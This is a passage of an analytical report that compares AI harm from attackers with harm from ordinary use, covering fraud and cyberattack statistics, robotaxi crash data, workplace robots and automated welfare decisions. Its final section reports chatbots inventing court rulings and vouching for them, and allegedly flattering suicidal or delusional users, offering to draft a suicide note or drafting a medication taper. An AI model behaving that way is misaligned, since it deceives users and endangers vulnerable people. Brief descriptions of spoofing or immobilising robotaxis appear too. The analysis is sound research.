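| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The growth in the last column matters more than the growth in the total. Until 2025, every listed attacker used AI as an assistant, for example to write text or fake a face. In 2026, AI systems carried out some or all of the attack in nearly half the cases, although they carried out the entire attack alone in only 25 of the 289.

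The list combines crimes that other statistics count separately. All five entries for 2023 involve cloned voices or faked faces, and later ones include a romance scam with fake pictures of Brad Pitt. A victim of one of these could also appear in the FBI's fraud figures, so adding the two records could count the same harm twice. Several entries are failed attempts, such as a call imitating Ferrari's chief executive. For 201 of the 289 attacks, the information comes from only one independent publisher per attack, often one with its own reasons for announcing a discovery.

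Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves, has seen the same trend. On 24 November 2026 it announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency gave no number. It also said these AI tools' activity was noisy and easy to detect. If defenders notice AI-driven attacks more readily than quiet human ones, the recorded share of attacks that are AI-driven will be higher than the true share.

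Japan's figures on data breaches do not show whether AI was involved. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026) lists 166 reports of such leaks in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose fivefold from September to October.

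Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI tools, but the commission's table does not record whether they did. The timing fits the British statement, and sudden rises in two distant countries suggest a common cause. This is some evidence that AI contributed, but it does not show how many attacks used AI.

The 830 reports may cover fewer than 830 attacks, because when someone breaks into a contractor's system and a company's customer data is stored there, both the contractor and the company may file a report. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on one service run by the Japanese firm Plaid that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed its own report, that attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from April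 to mid-October.

A survey by the MM Research Institute, cited in the same article, suggests that such cases are becoming more common. Until the summer, the institute found fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of cloud services for businesses. In November it found 52, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. So part of October's jump probably reflects attackers choosing targets that hold many companies' data. The commission's total for people whose data has leaked since April is 260 million. This is more than twice Japan's population because the commission counts a person again each time their data leaks.

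### What AI companies can see

Victims usually have to guess whether an attacker used AI, but the company that runs the model can look at the attacker's prompts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on misuse they have found, and such disclosures provide some of the firmest cases on record. For example, all five entries for February 2024 in *AI Hacking Incidents* concern hacking groups that used ChatGPT. The site grades all five as confirmed, and in each the AI only assisted a human. An entry from a year later concerns romance scammers in Cambodia who also used ChatGPT.

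Company reports on misuse are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, and sometimes of how much the model contributed, but poor evidence of how common that misuse is. Companies choose which cases to investigate and which to publish, and they leave out the total volume of use, so readers cannot calculate what share of use is misuse.

The number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of harm. It goes up when criminals become more active, but also when the company hires more investigators or when one persistent scammer keeps opening new accounts. A company with a high number may be looking harder than its competitors. Companies also ban accounts for breaking their rules, whether or not anyone was harmed.

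The companies also can't see some misuse. The British agency attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to hacking software combined with either cheap open models, which people can run without the developer's involvement, or access bought from illegal resellers. Only 119 of the 289 listed attacks have a named model. If attackers keep moving to open models, the companies' reports could show falling misuse while the harm grows.

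### Sexual imagery and extortion

Dollar losses are a nearly useless measure of the harm from sexual abuse. In 2025 the FBI received 7,239 complaints involving crimes against children and labelled 214 of them, about 3 per cent, as AI-related. Reported losses in those 214 cases totalled $9,866, less than a tenth of the loss in a single typical case of AI-related investment fraud.

Counting complaints also has problems. One complaint may involve a single fake picture or hundreds, and a child may not know that classmates are passing around a fake nude of them, so it may go unreported. The FBI's label covers any complaint about a crime against a child that refers to AI, so some of the 214 complaints may not be about AI-made images.

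The best-documented related crime is sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The complaint centre received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025 and passed over 5,700 that involved minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the main American clearing house for such reports. Adding the two bodies' figures together would therefore count some children twice. Only 1,764 complaints about extortion of any kind were AI-related, so AI appears to play a small part. Often the victim has sent real images to someone they believed was a friend their own age, so the criminal doesn't need to fake any.

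But the FBI notes that shame keeps many victims from reporting, and it is hard to know whether fake images make this better or worse. Victims who know the picture is fake might find it easier to go to the police, or they might expect nobody to believe them. Complaint data also cannot separate misuse from harm by design.

### How much would have happened anyway?

These figures all count crimes in which AI played some part. Measuring the harm AI added would require subtracting the harm the same criminals would have done without it. Editors of the AI Incident Database apply a similar "but-for" test to individual incidents, but no crime agency applies one to its totals.

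Fraud was already growing very fast before convincing voice clones were widely available. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out in late November. They then took three years to double, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. Growth therefore slowed in percentage terms after 2022, whereas one would expect it to speed up if cheap generative AI had transformed fraud. The trend in dollars is less clear, since the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the two largest of the period.

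The losses in AI-related complaints are also too small to explain the recent growth in total losses, which rose by $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all $893 million of those losses, they would equal about a fifth of the increase. AI use that victims didn't notice could account for more, but the evidence for it would have to come from other sources.

Much of this fraud still relies on human labour. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams, which took $7.2 billion from Americans in 2025, as largely the work of organised gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the scamming. These gangs can defraud people without a chatbot, but using one lets them hold far more conversations at once and might help them reach victims they would otherwise never have contacted. How much AI adds depends on whether the gangs had been short of labour or of gullible targets,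 which nobody seems to have measured.

The British agency's statement on cyberattacks can support either side of the argument over how much harm AI has added. According to Martin, the agency found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A sceptic could reasonably say that AI has added little. But the agency also said that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might have gone unnoticed for years. If the victim would have replaced the key before an attacker found it without AI, the whole break-in counts as harm added by AI, even though any competent hacker could have done it.

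The timing of the evidence also calls for some caution. AI had been uncovering software flaws in large numbers, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that at the start of November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws. Three weeks later the agency announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true, because attackers who switch to AI tools increase the number of AI-assisted attacks but not necessarily the total number of attacks. Japan's October figures are the best sign so far that the total has also risen. If AI caused that increase, most of it is added harm, whether or not the methods are new.

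Sexual imagery is probably the category where AI has added the largest share of the harm. People could fake a nude photograph long before generative AI, but it took skill and time, and few teenagers would have done it to a classmate. AI adds little to extortion that uses real images.

For fraud, the range above can at least be adjusted to exclude losses that would have happened without AI. If half of the AI-related losses would have happened anyway, AI added between $1.5 billion and $4 billion of harm in 2025. If nine-tenths would have, it added between $0.3 billion and $0.8 billion. The historical figures fit the second assumption at least as well as the first. Misuse would still be a serious cause of harm under either assumption, but citing the full $8 billion as damage done by AI probably overstates the harm several times over.

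## Vehicles, robots and the case that ordinary use is the largest cause

Most of the crimes in the FBI's figures cost their victims money, but an AI system that steers a car can kill someone. The vast majority of collisions in the crash records of such systems seem to have been unintended. These records are the best evidence that ordinary use is the largest cause of AI harm, but they are harder to interpret than they look because a self-driving car replaces a human driver who would have had crashes too.

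### What companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automation. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply only to companies named in the order, not to private owners. The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. These are carmakers, equipment and software makers, and firms that run automated vehicles.

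The order separates automated driving systems from driver assistance. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Robotaxis, including those of Alphabet's Waymo, have one. Driver assistance (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and controls speed at the same time, but a person must watch the road throughout. Millions of private cars have it.

In both cases, a crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the system was in use at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Handing control back to the driver just before impact therefore doesn't exempt a crash from reporting. The other reporting conditions depend on the technology.

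| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An airbag went off | Report within five days | Report within five days |
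| A tow truck took a vehicle away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage only, probably above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Lesser damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |

An allegation is enough to trigger the duty to report, whether or not the company has checked it. Late or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

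The 2025 amendment loosened the reporting rules. Before it, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. They also had to report automated-vehicle crashes no matter how slight the damage, and driver-assistance crashes that ended only in a tow. Two companies with a stake in the same vehicle often filed separate reports on one crash, which the amendment mostly prevents. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

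The older reports include many trivial incidents, such as a vehicle running over small debris or hitting the arm of a parking gate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports on highly automated vehicles for July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of those incidents because the vehicle was off the public road, a person was driving it, or nothing worth calling a crash had occurred. All three work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

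### How many crashes

The most recent count of crashes involving automated driving systems runs to August 2026. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) identified 2,450 distinct crashes on public roads since 2021 from 3,773 filings. Two-thirds of the crashes happened after 2024, as robotaxi fleets grew.

The number of serious crashes depends on whether a tow counts as serious. Of the 2,450 crashes, 1,052 (43 per cent) involved at least a minor visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. But robotaxi companies send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. The automated vehicle alone needed towing in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed it in 159. If tows no longer count as a sign of severity, 319 crashes (13 per cent) were serious.

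Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a highly automated vehicle in the reports up to the end of 2024, and they thought it very unlikely that the press would have missed one. Automated vehicles have hurt pedestrians in a few well-known cases, none of which involved an attacker. In 2018, before the period those reports cover, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023 a car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In 2026 US crash investigators opened a case on a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

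Driver assistance has the worse record of deaths, and its data are less complete. NHTSA counted 392 crashes, with six deaths and five serious injuries, in its first data summary, which ran to May 2022. In 2026 the agency forecast about 3,704 new reports a year, a figure it produced to estimate the paperwork involved and describes as on the high side. Still, a crash is reportable only if it involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a struck road user.

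The true number could easily be higher. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, a robotaxi sends its operator detailed data after a crash, but the maker of a private car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on. Manufacturers whose cars transmit more data therefore report more crashes, even if their cars are no more dangerous.

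Most driver-assistance crashes would count as ordinary use, even when the driver behaved badly. Someone who answers messages while the car steers is reckless but doesn't mean to hurt anyone, so the crash is a failure of human oversight, the system, or both.

Many robotaxi crashes are harder to count as AI harm at all. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026), Wiacek and a team of NHTSA analysts sorted 1,493 crashes up to June 2025 by type. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60 per cent of the crashes that occurred with the system engaged. Among cars and other light vehicles, the largest group was rear-end collisions (446 cases), and in 97 per cent of those the other vehicle ran into the automated one. In most of the third-largest group, another driver backed into the automated vehicle.

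Few of these crashes would qualify under the AI Incident Database's "but-for" test. If a human taxi driver had been waiting at the same red light, the driver behind would probably have hit that car instead. The exceptions are crashes in which the automated car stopped where or how a human driver would not have. A count that treats all 2,450 crashes as harm caused by AI in ordinary use would therefore consist mostly of human drivers' mistakes.

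### Has anyone attacked the driving system?

An attacker might try to make a robotaxi drive dangerously by breaking into its software, feeding its sensors false signals or altering the road markings it relies on. Researchers have shown in experiments that some of these attacks can work, but under the AI Incident Database's definitions those demonstrations are "issues", not incidents.

Researchers can't filter the crash records for deliberate interference because the records have no field for it. The list of data fields in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which applied until June 2025, has 137 entries, including nine for the weather and eleven for where the vehicle was hit, but none for interference. California has collected its own reports since 2014, and California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025) has no column for it either.

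A company that suspected an attack could describe it in the free-text narrative. The company writes this text itself and may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential as business information. Some companies have withheld so much that IIHS (2026), in its comments on the order, urged the agency to forbid redacting entire narratives.

The published analyses don't settle how many crashes attacks caused, because Jang, Wiacek and Teoh's team all sorted crashes by how the vehicles moved and collided, with no category for sabotage. Wiacek classified 71 of 1,437 light-vehicle crashes as "other" and three as unknown. Even if all 74 were attacks, which is very unlikely, they would make up about 5 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher, though, because an attack could also have ended in what looked like an ordinary rear-end collision.

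People have also attacked robotaxis as property. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned a Waymo car, and in June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles burned several more. These attacks were deliberate, but the AI did not cause the damage. Some vandalism may still enter the crash data, because the order defines a crash as any damaging impact between a vehicle and another road user. Read literally, that includes a pedestrian kicking in the door of a stopped robotaxi.

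Some interference falls between arson and hacking because it affects the driving system without making it dangerous. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. This was an attack on an AI system because it exploited the system's cautious design to stop it from doing its job. It usually blocked a lane and annoyed a passenger, and without a collision there was nothing to report under the federal order. These incidents and the burned cars show hostility to robotaxis, but they don't show that attackers are a leading cause of the injuries robotaxis cause.

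### Gross and net harm

An AI's gross harm from driving includes every crash that happened while it was driving. Its net harm is the number of crashes beyond what human drivers would have had over the same miles. The subtraction is the same as for fraud, but here the result can be negative.

Estimating net harm requires mileage data, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless operation with human drivers in the same areas and years, leaving out freeways, which Waymo did not then use. According to Collision Repair Mag, the human drivers had 900,509 crashes reported to the police over about 222 billion miles.

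Choosing which Waymo crashes to include in the comparison was harder. Waymo had to report scrapes that a private motorist would have ignored, and motorists also fail to report many crashes that they should. The IIHS team cites an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police. The three researchers therefore read each Waymo narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the rest.

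IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, counting doubtful cases as well as clear ones. That crash rate is 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

| Type of crash or place | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| All crashes that people would report to the police | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
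| Crashes involving a single vehicle | 85% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which human drivers would have had two or three crashes at the overall human rate. San Francisco is a more serious exception, because Waymo drove many more miles there and the gap was only half as large as elsewhere.

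TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, that is 64 crashes for Waymo and about 203 for human drivers. Waymo's gross harm was therefore 64 crashes, but its net harm was about −139, meaning about 139 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had.

The count of 64 is subject to chance. If crashes occur independently, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 49 to 82, which puts the reduction between about 60 and 76 per cent. The researchers' judgment about which crashes to include adds some more uncertainty. When Jang had a language model apply a similar rule, it accepted 27 per cent of the crashes, while the IIHS team had accepted 22 per cent. Scaling up the 64 crashes in that proportion gives about 79, which would still put Waymo's rate 61 per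 cent below the human one. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the IIHS team had mistakenly excluded about 139 reportable crashes.

Another objection is that robotaxis might cause crashes that look like other people's fault. A car that brakes sharply for no visible reason risks being hit from behind, and the police would usually blame the driver who hit it. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, driverless cars ran into someone else only 0.12 times for each time that someone ran into them (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23), whereas the ratio for human drivers is one to one. Either careful driving or provoking others could produce that ratio. The IIHS figures help to separate the two explanations, because a fleet that provoked rear-end collisions ought to suffer more of them per mile than human drivers do, and Waymo suffered 40 per cent fewer.

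Other studies also find that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's own staff carried out the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96 per cent rarer than for human drivers (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). It found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse.

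Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

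Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, four times the distance in the IIHS study. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's own more recent figure, which is better than any independent one. The cars may plausibly have improved, but the company chose the comparison, so the IIHS result is safer to rely on.

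Waymo's results are a problem for the view that ordinary use causes most of the harm. Ordinary use accounts for practically all the crashes of driverless cars when harm is counted gross, but when harm is counted net, it prevents more crashes than it causes. If ordinary use prevented a net 139 crashes and attackers caused one, the total would be −138, and neither side would have a meaningful share of it. A single successful attacker would then be the largest cause of added harm, even though attackers have hurt almost nobody in this field.

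The dispute is therefore partly about whether people mean net or gross harm. Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis should look at net harm. Gross harm is the right measure for asking who got hurt and how. A court dealing with the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged, for example, can't discount her injuries because other pedestrians were safer that year. Even in her case, though, the human driver who hit her first caused part of the injury, and the automated car added the harm from the dragging.

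Waymo's result can't be generalised to all cars. Cruise published too little mileage for a comparison, and 35 per cent of its crashes were serious enough for someone to report to the police, against 18 or 19 per cent for other companies. For driver assistance, NHTSA doesn't collect the number of equipped vehicles or the miles they travel with the system on. Drivers also tend to use these systems on open highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so a simple comparison with all driving would make the systems look safer than they are. The early data include six deaths, but the crash reports don't show whether the systems did more good than harm overall. Driver assistance therefore remains the ordinary-use view's strongest candidate for deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

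### Robots in factories and operating theatres

Robots have been killing workers for decades, almost always by accident. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne, of the US workplace-safety research institute, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for descriptions that mentioned robots and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Fixed robots accounted for 83 per cent of the deaths. In 78 per cent, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance on the robot.

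The usual danger arises when a person enters a factory robot's fenced area to clear a jam or repair a part. If the power is still on, the arm may complete its cycle or start unexpectedly, with enough force to crush a chest. The standard defence is to cut the power and lock it off before anyone goes in. Of Hoffmann's mechanisms, these deaths look most like failures of human oversight or integration harm, since the arm often moved exactly as programmed.

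Non-fatal injuries follow a similar pattern. American employers under federal jurisdiction must report any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents and mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mainly broke legs and feet.

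Both counts are probably too low. They include only cases whose short description contains "robot" or a similar word, and an employer may have written "automated palletiser" instead. The severe-injury reports also leave out the many states that run their own workplace-safety programmes. Neither problem would hide sabotage more than accidents, though a co-worker's malicious act might be hard to tell from a careless restart.

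Surgical robots have produced far more reports. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, covers 10,624 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. They included 144 deaths, 1,391 patient injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient in 14.7 per cent of all reports, electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5 per cent, and an instrument made an unintended movement in 8.6 per cent.

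A report of a death in this collection doesn't establish that the robot caused it. Patients also die in operations without robots, from bleeding or from the disease that brought them there, so the 144 deaths are gross harm in the loosest sense. The combined rate of injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures over the years, which suggests that reports increased mainly because use did. Counts of chatbot harm have the same problem, since they mix how much people use chatbots with how risky each use is.

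More importantly, many of these machines contain no AI in the modern sense. A typical welding robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed, and the surgical robots of that period copied the movements of a surgeon's hands. Neither learned from data. Adding their 185 deaths to the total for AI would therefore inflate the count for ordinary use with deaths that have little to do with AI.

The robot studies still provide some indirect evidence. They describe how, when people work close to powerful machines under software control, workers skip a lockout, parts break, and somebody stands in the wrong place. A robot that learns will share those hazards, and the people around it may find its behaviour harder to predict. Attackers have little to gain from injuring a warehouse worker, but they can make money with a cloned voice. This difference in motive is probably the main reason deliberate harm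 dominates some records of AI and hardly appears in others. The analogy is weaker for attacks on the machines themselves, because an old factory arm may have no connection to the outside world, while a robot that takes instructions over the internet gives an attacker more ways in.

### The rule of three

If a search through many crashes turned up no attacks at all, attacks could still make up a small share of crashes, and the search could have missed them by luck. Statisticians have a short formula for how large that share could be. Suppose that each crash has the same probability *p* of being an attack, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* crashes is an attack is then

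(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. When *p* is small, that happens when *n* × *p* is about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. If none of 300 crashes involved an attack, for example, one can be fairly confident that attacks make up less than 1 per cent of crashes.

Applied to Jang's 2,450 crashes, the rule gives a limit of 3/2,450, or 0.12 per cent. But the zero is an assumption here, because none of the published analyses looked for attacks. The result also assumes that anyone reading the reports would recognise an attack. If they would recognise only a fraction *d* of attacks, the limit rises to 3/(*d* × *n*), where *n* is the number of crashes.

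| Crashes or deaths, assuming no recognised attack among them | Limit if readers recognise every attack | Limit if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2,450 crashes with automated driving (Jang) | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 1,493 crashes with automated driving (Wiacek) | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 64 driverless Waymo crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 4.7% | 47% |
| 41 deaths involving robots at work (Layne) | 7.3% | 73% |

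The rows can't be combined into a stronger result because the three sets of vehicle crashes overlap heavily. The samples in the last two rows are also too small to rule out much. Even if investigators never missed an attack, 41 deaths without a known attack would be compatible with attackers causing one death in 14.

*d* is probably well below 1. Company narratives leave out facts that are much easier to notice than a manipulated sensor. Jang found 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency in the proper field, but at least 237 of the narratives didn't mention the police. At least 20 of 112 narratives didn't mention an airbag. Some attacks would also look like the most common kind of crash. If someone projected a false obstacle onto the road, a robotaxi might brake and the driver behind might hit it. The report would then describe an ordinary rear-end collision.

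Robotaxis carry many cameras and store detailed logs, so their operators can study a crash far more closely than the police can study an ordinary one. Operators also have a motive to mention an attacker, since the alternative is to blame their own software. They would probably notice someone shining a laser at the car but might well miss a subtle manipulation of its sensor data.

If attackers had caused a tenth of the 2,450 crashes and nobody had recognised a single case, *d* would have to be about 1 in 80. That seems far too low for a closely monitored fleet, so ordinary driving, by people and by machines, almost certainly caused the great majority of these crashes.

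If *d* is zero for some kind of attack, the formula gives no limit for that kind, however many miles are driven or crashes occur. Adding a field for suspected interference to the reporting form would help, provided companies had to check the logs before filling it in. The rule also assumes that crashes are independent. One tampered software update sent to an entire fleet would break that assumption, because it could cause hundreds of crashes in one afternoon.

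## Chatbots, automated decisions and harm from ordinary use

Most AI systems produce text, scores or decisions rather than physical movement, and the harm comes when someone acts on these outputs. This happens in courts, police stations and welfare offices, and in private conversations with chatbots. The ordinary-use view therefore applies well beyond vehicles and robots. But no regulator collects these cases the way NHTSA collects crash reports, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and the press.

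### Invented rulings, a wrong arrest and false debts

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury, filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a decision was real, and it answered yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined Mata's two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

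A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, and a fake ruling with a plausible name and volume number can fit as well as a real one. Nobody had attacked ChatGPT, and many people use it for research, so this was an AI failure in ordinary use. The lawyers made it worse by not checking the rulings. In *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Williams and Scurrell argue that the damage from such an error grows with what the user has the authority to do. A lawyer who cites a fake ruling can lose a client's case, while a student who does the same loses marks.

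Failed oversight played a larger part in the arrest of Robert Williams. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after face-recognition software matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photo. The match report carried a warning that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people on a face-recognition result alone.

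Hoffmann searched the AI Incident Database and found at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after a false match, which she classes as AI failures. For the Detroit case, failed oversight seems the better label. Face recognition often returns the wrong face from a poor image, which is why the report carried its warning, and the line-up could not correct the error because the witness had seen only the same video. The case counts as ordinary use under either label, so the choice affects who should fix the problem but not the split between harm from attackers and harm from ordinary use.

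People who check a machine's output tend to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They also tend to stay close to the first answer they see. But sometimes the institution gives them good reason not to overrule the machine. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that scores American patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Many states require doctors to consult it before prescribing, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore follow the score, and some patients in severe pain can't get the drugs they need.

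The largest of these cases is an Australian welfare scheme called Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would flag A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits and demand repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. A federal court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

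The software calculated as intended. The harm came from using yearly averages to judge people whose income varied, and from making them disprove the result, so this is integration harm. The case is borderline on intent, however, because officials went ahead even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, which looks more like recklessness than an accident.

Robodebt's method, dividing by 26, is not AI in any modern sense, but the AI Incident Database lists it because the database accepts automated decisions of many kinds. Anyone who excludes old welding robots because they merely repeat a programmed path should exclude Robodebt too, which would remove the biggest single example supporting the ordinary-use view. The Arkansas home-care algorithm is a similarly doubtful example of AI, because it worked from answers to a questionnaire and needed no advanced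 technology. It handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

Some schemes do meet a stricter definition of AI. In a scandal that pushed tens of thousands of parents into debt, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare-benefit claims for checking. But officials, not the model, decided to reclaim entire years of benefits over small mistakes, so the harm should not all be attributed to AI.

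### Chatbots and mental health

Chatbots based on large language models are AI by any definition, and the most serious allegations of harm from their ordinary use concern people who confided in them while suicidal or delusional. Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on one day in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

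The number of suits has grown quickly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge approved a request to coordinate 12 of them, as MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to the local news site Focal News in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Not all of the suits in these figures concern deaths. MLex describes all 12 of the early suits as wrongful-death cases, but the court's order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also lists one by Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is alive and blames ChatGPT for drawing him into a delusion. The newer suits are more varied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys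 general and share long identical passages, and another concerns the collection of children's data. The states accuse OpenAI of advertising a product as safe even though it failed to discourage suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

The other four October complaints came from private individuals. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three of them together. One of the three concerns a death, that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who killed himself in April 2026 after philosophical discussions with ChatGPT. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone, and that the conversations convinced his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer. If he is right, someone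 checking the messages one by one might have found little to object to.

Families or police have publicly linked the deaths of at least 20 chatbot users to their conversations with chatbots, and not all of the deaths were suicides. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in early 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive. If the allegation is true, this was a wrong output in ordinary use, much like an invented ruling but with far worse consequences.

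A suicide belongs under ordinary use if a chatbot contributed to it at all, even if the user broke the product's rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, say that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to draft his suicide note. OpenAI replied in court that he had misused the product, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He may have violated the company's terms of use, but misuse in a comparison of attackers with ordinary use means harming other people, so he does not count as an attacker.

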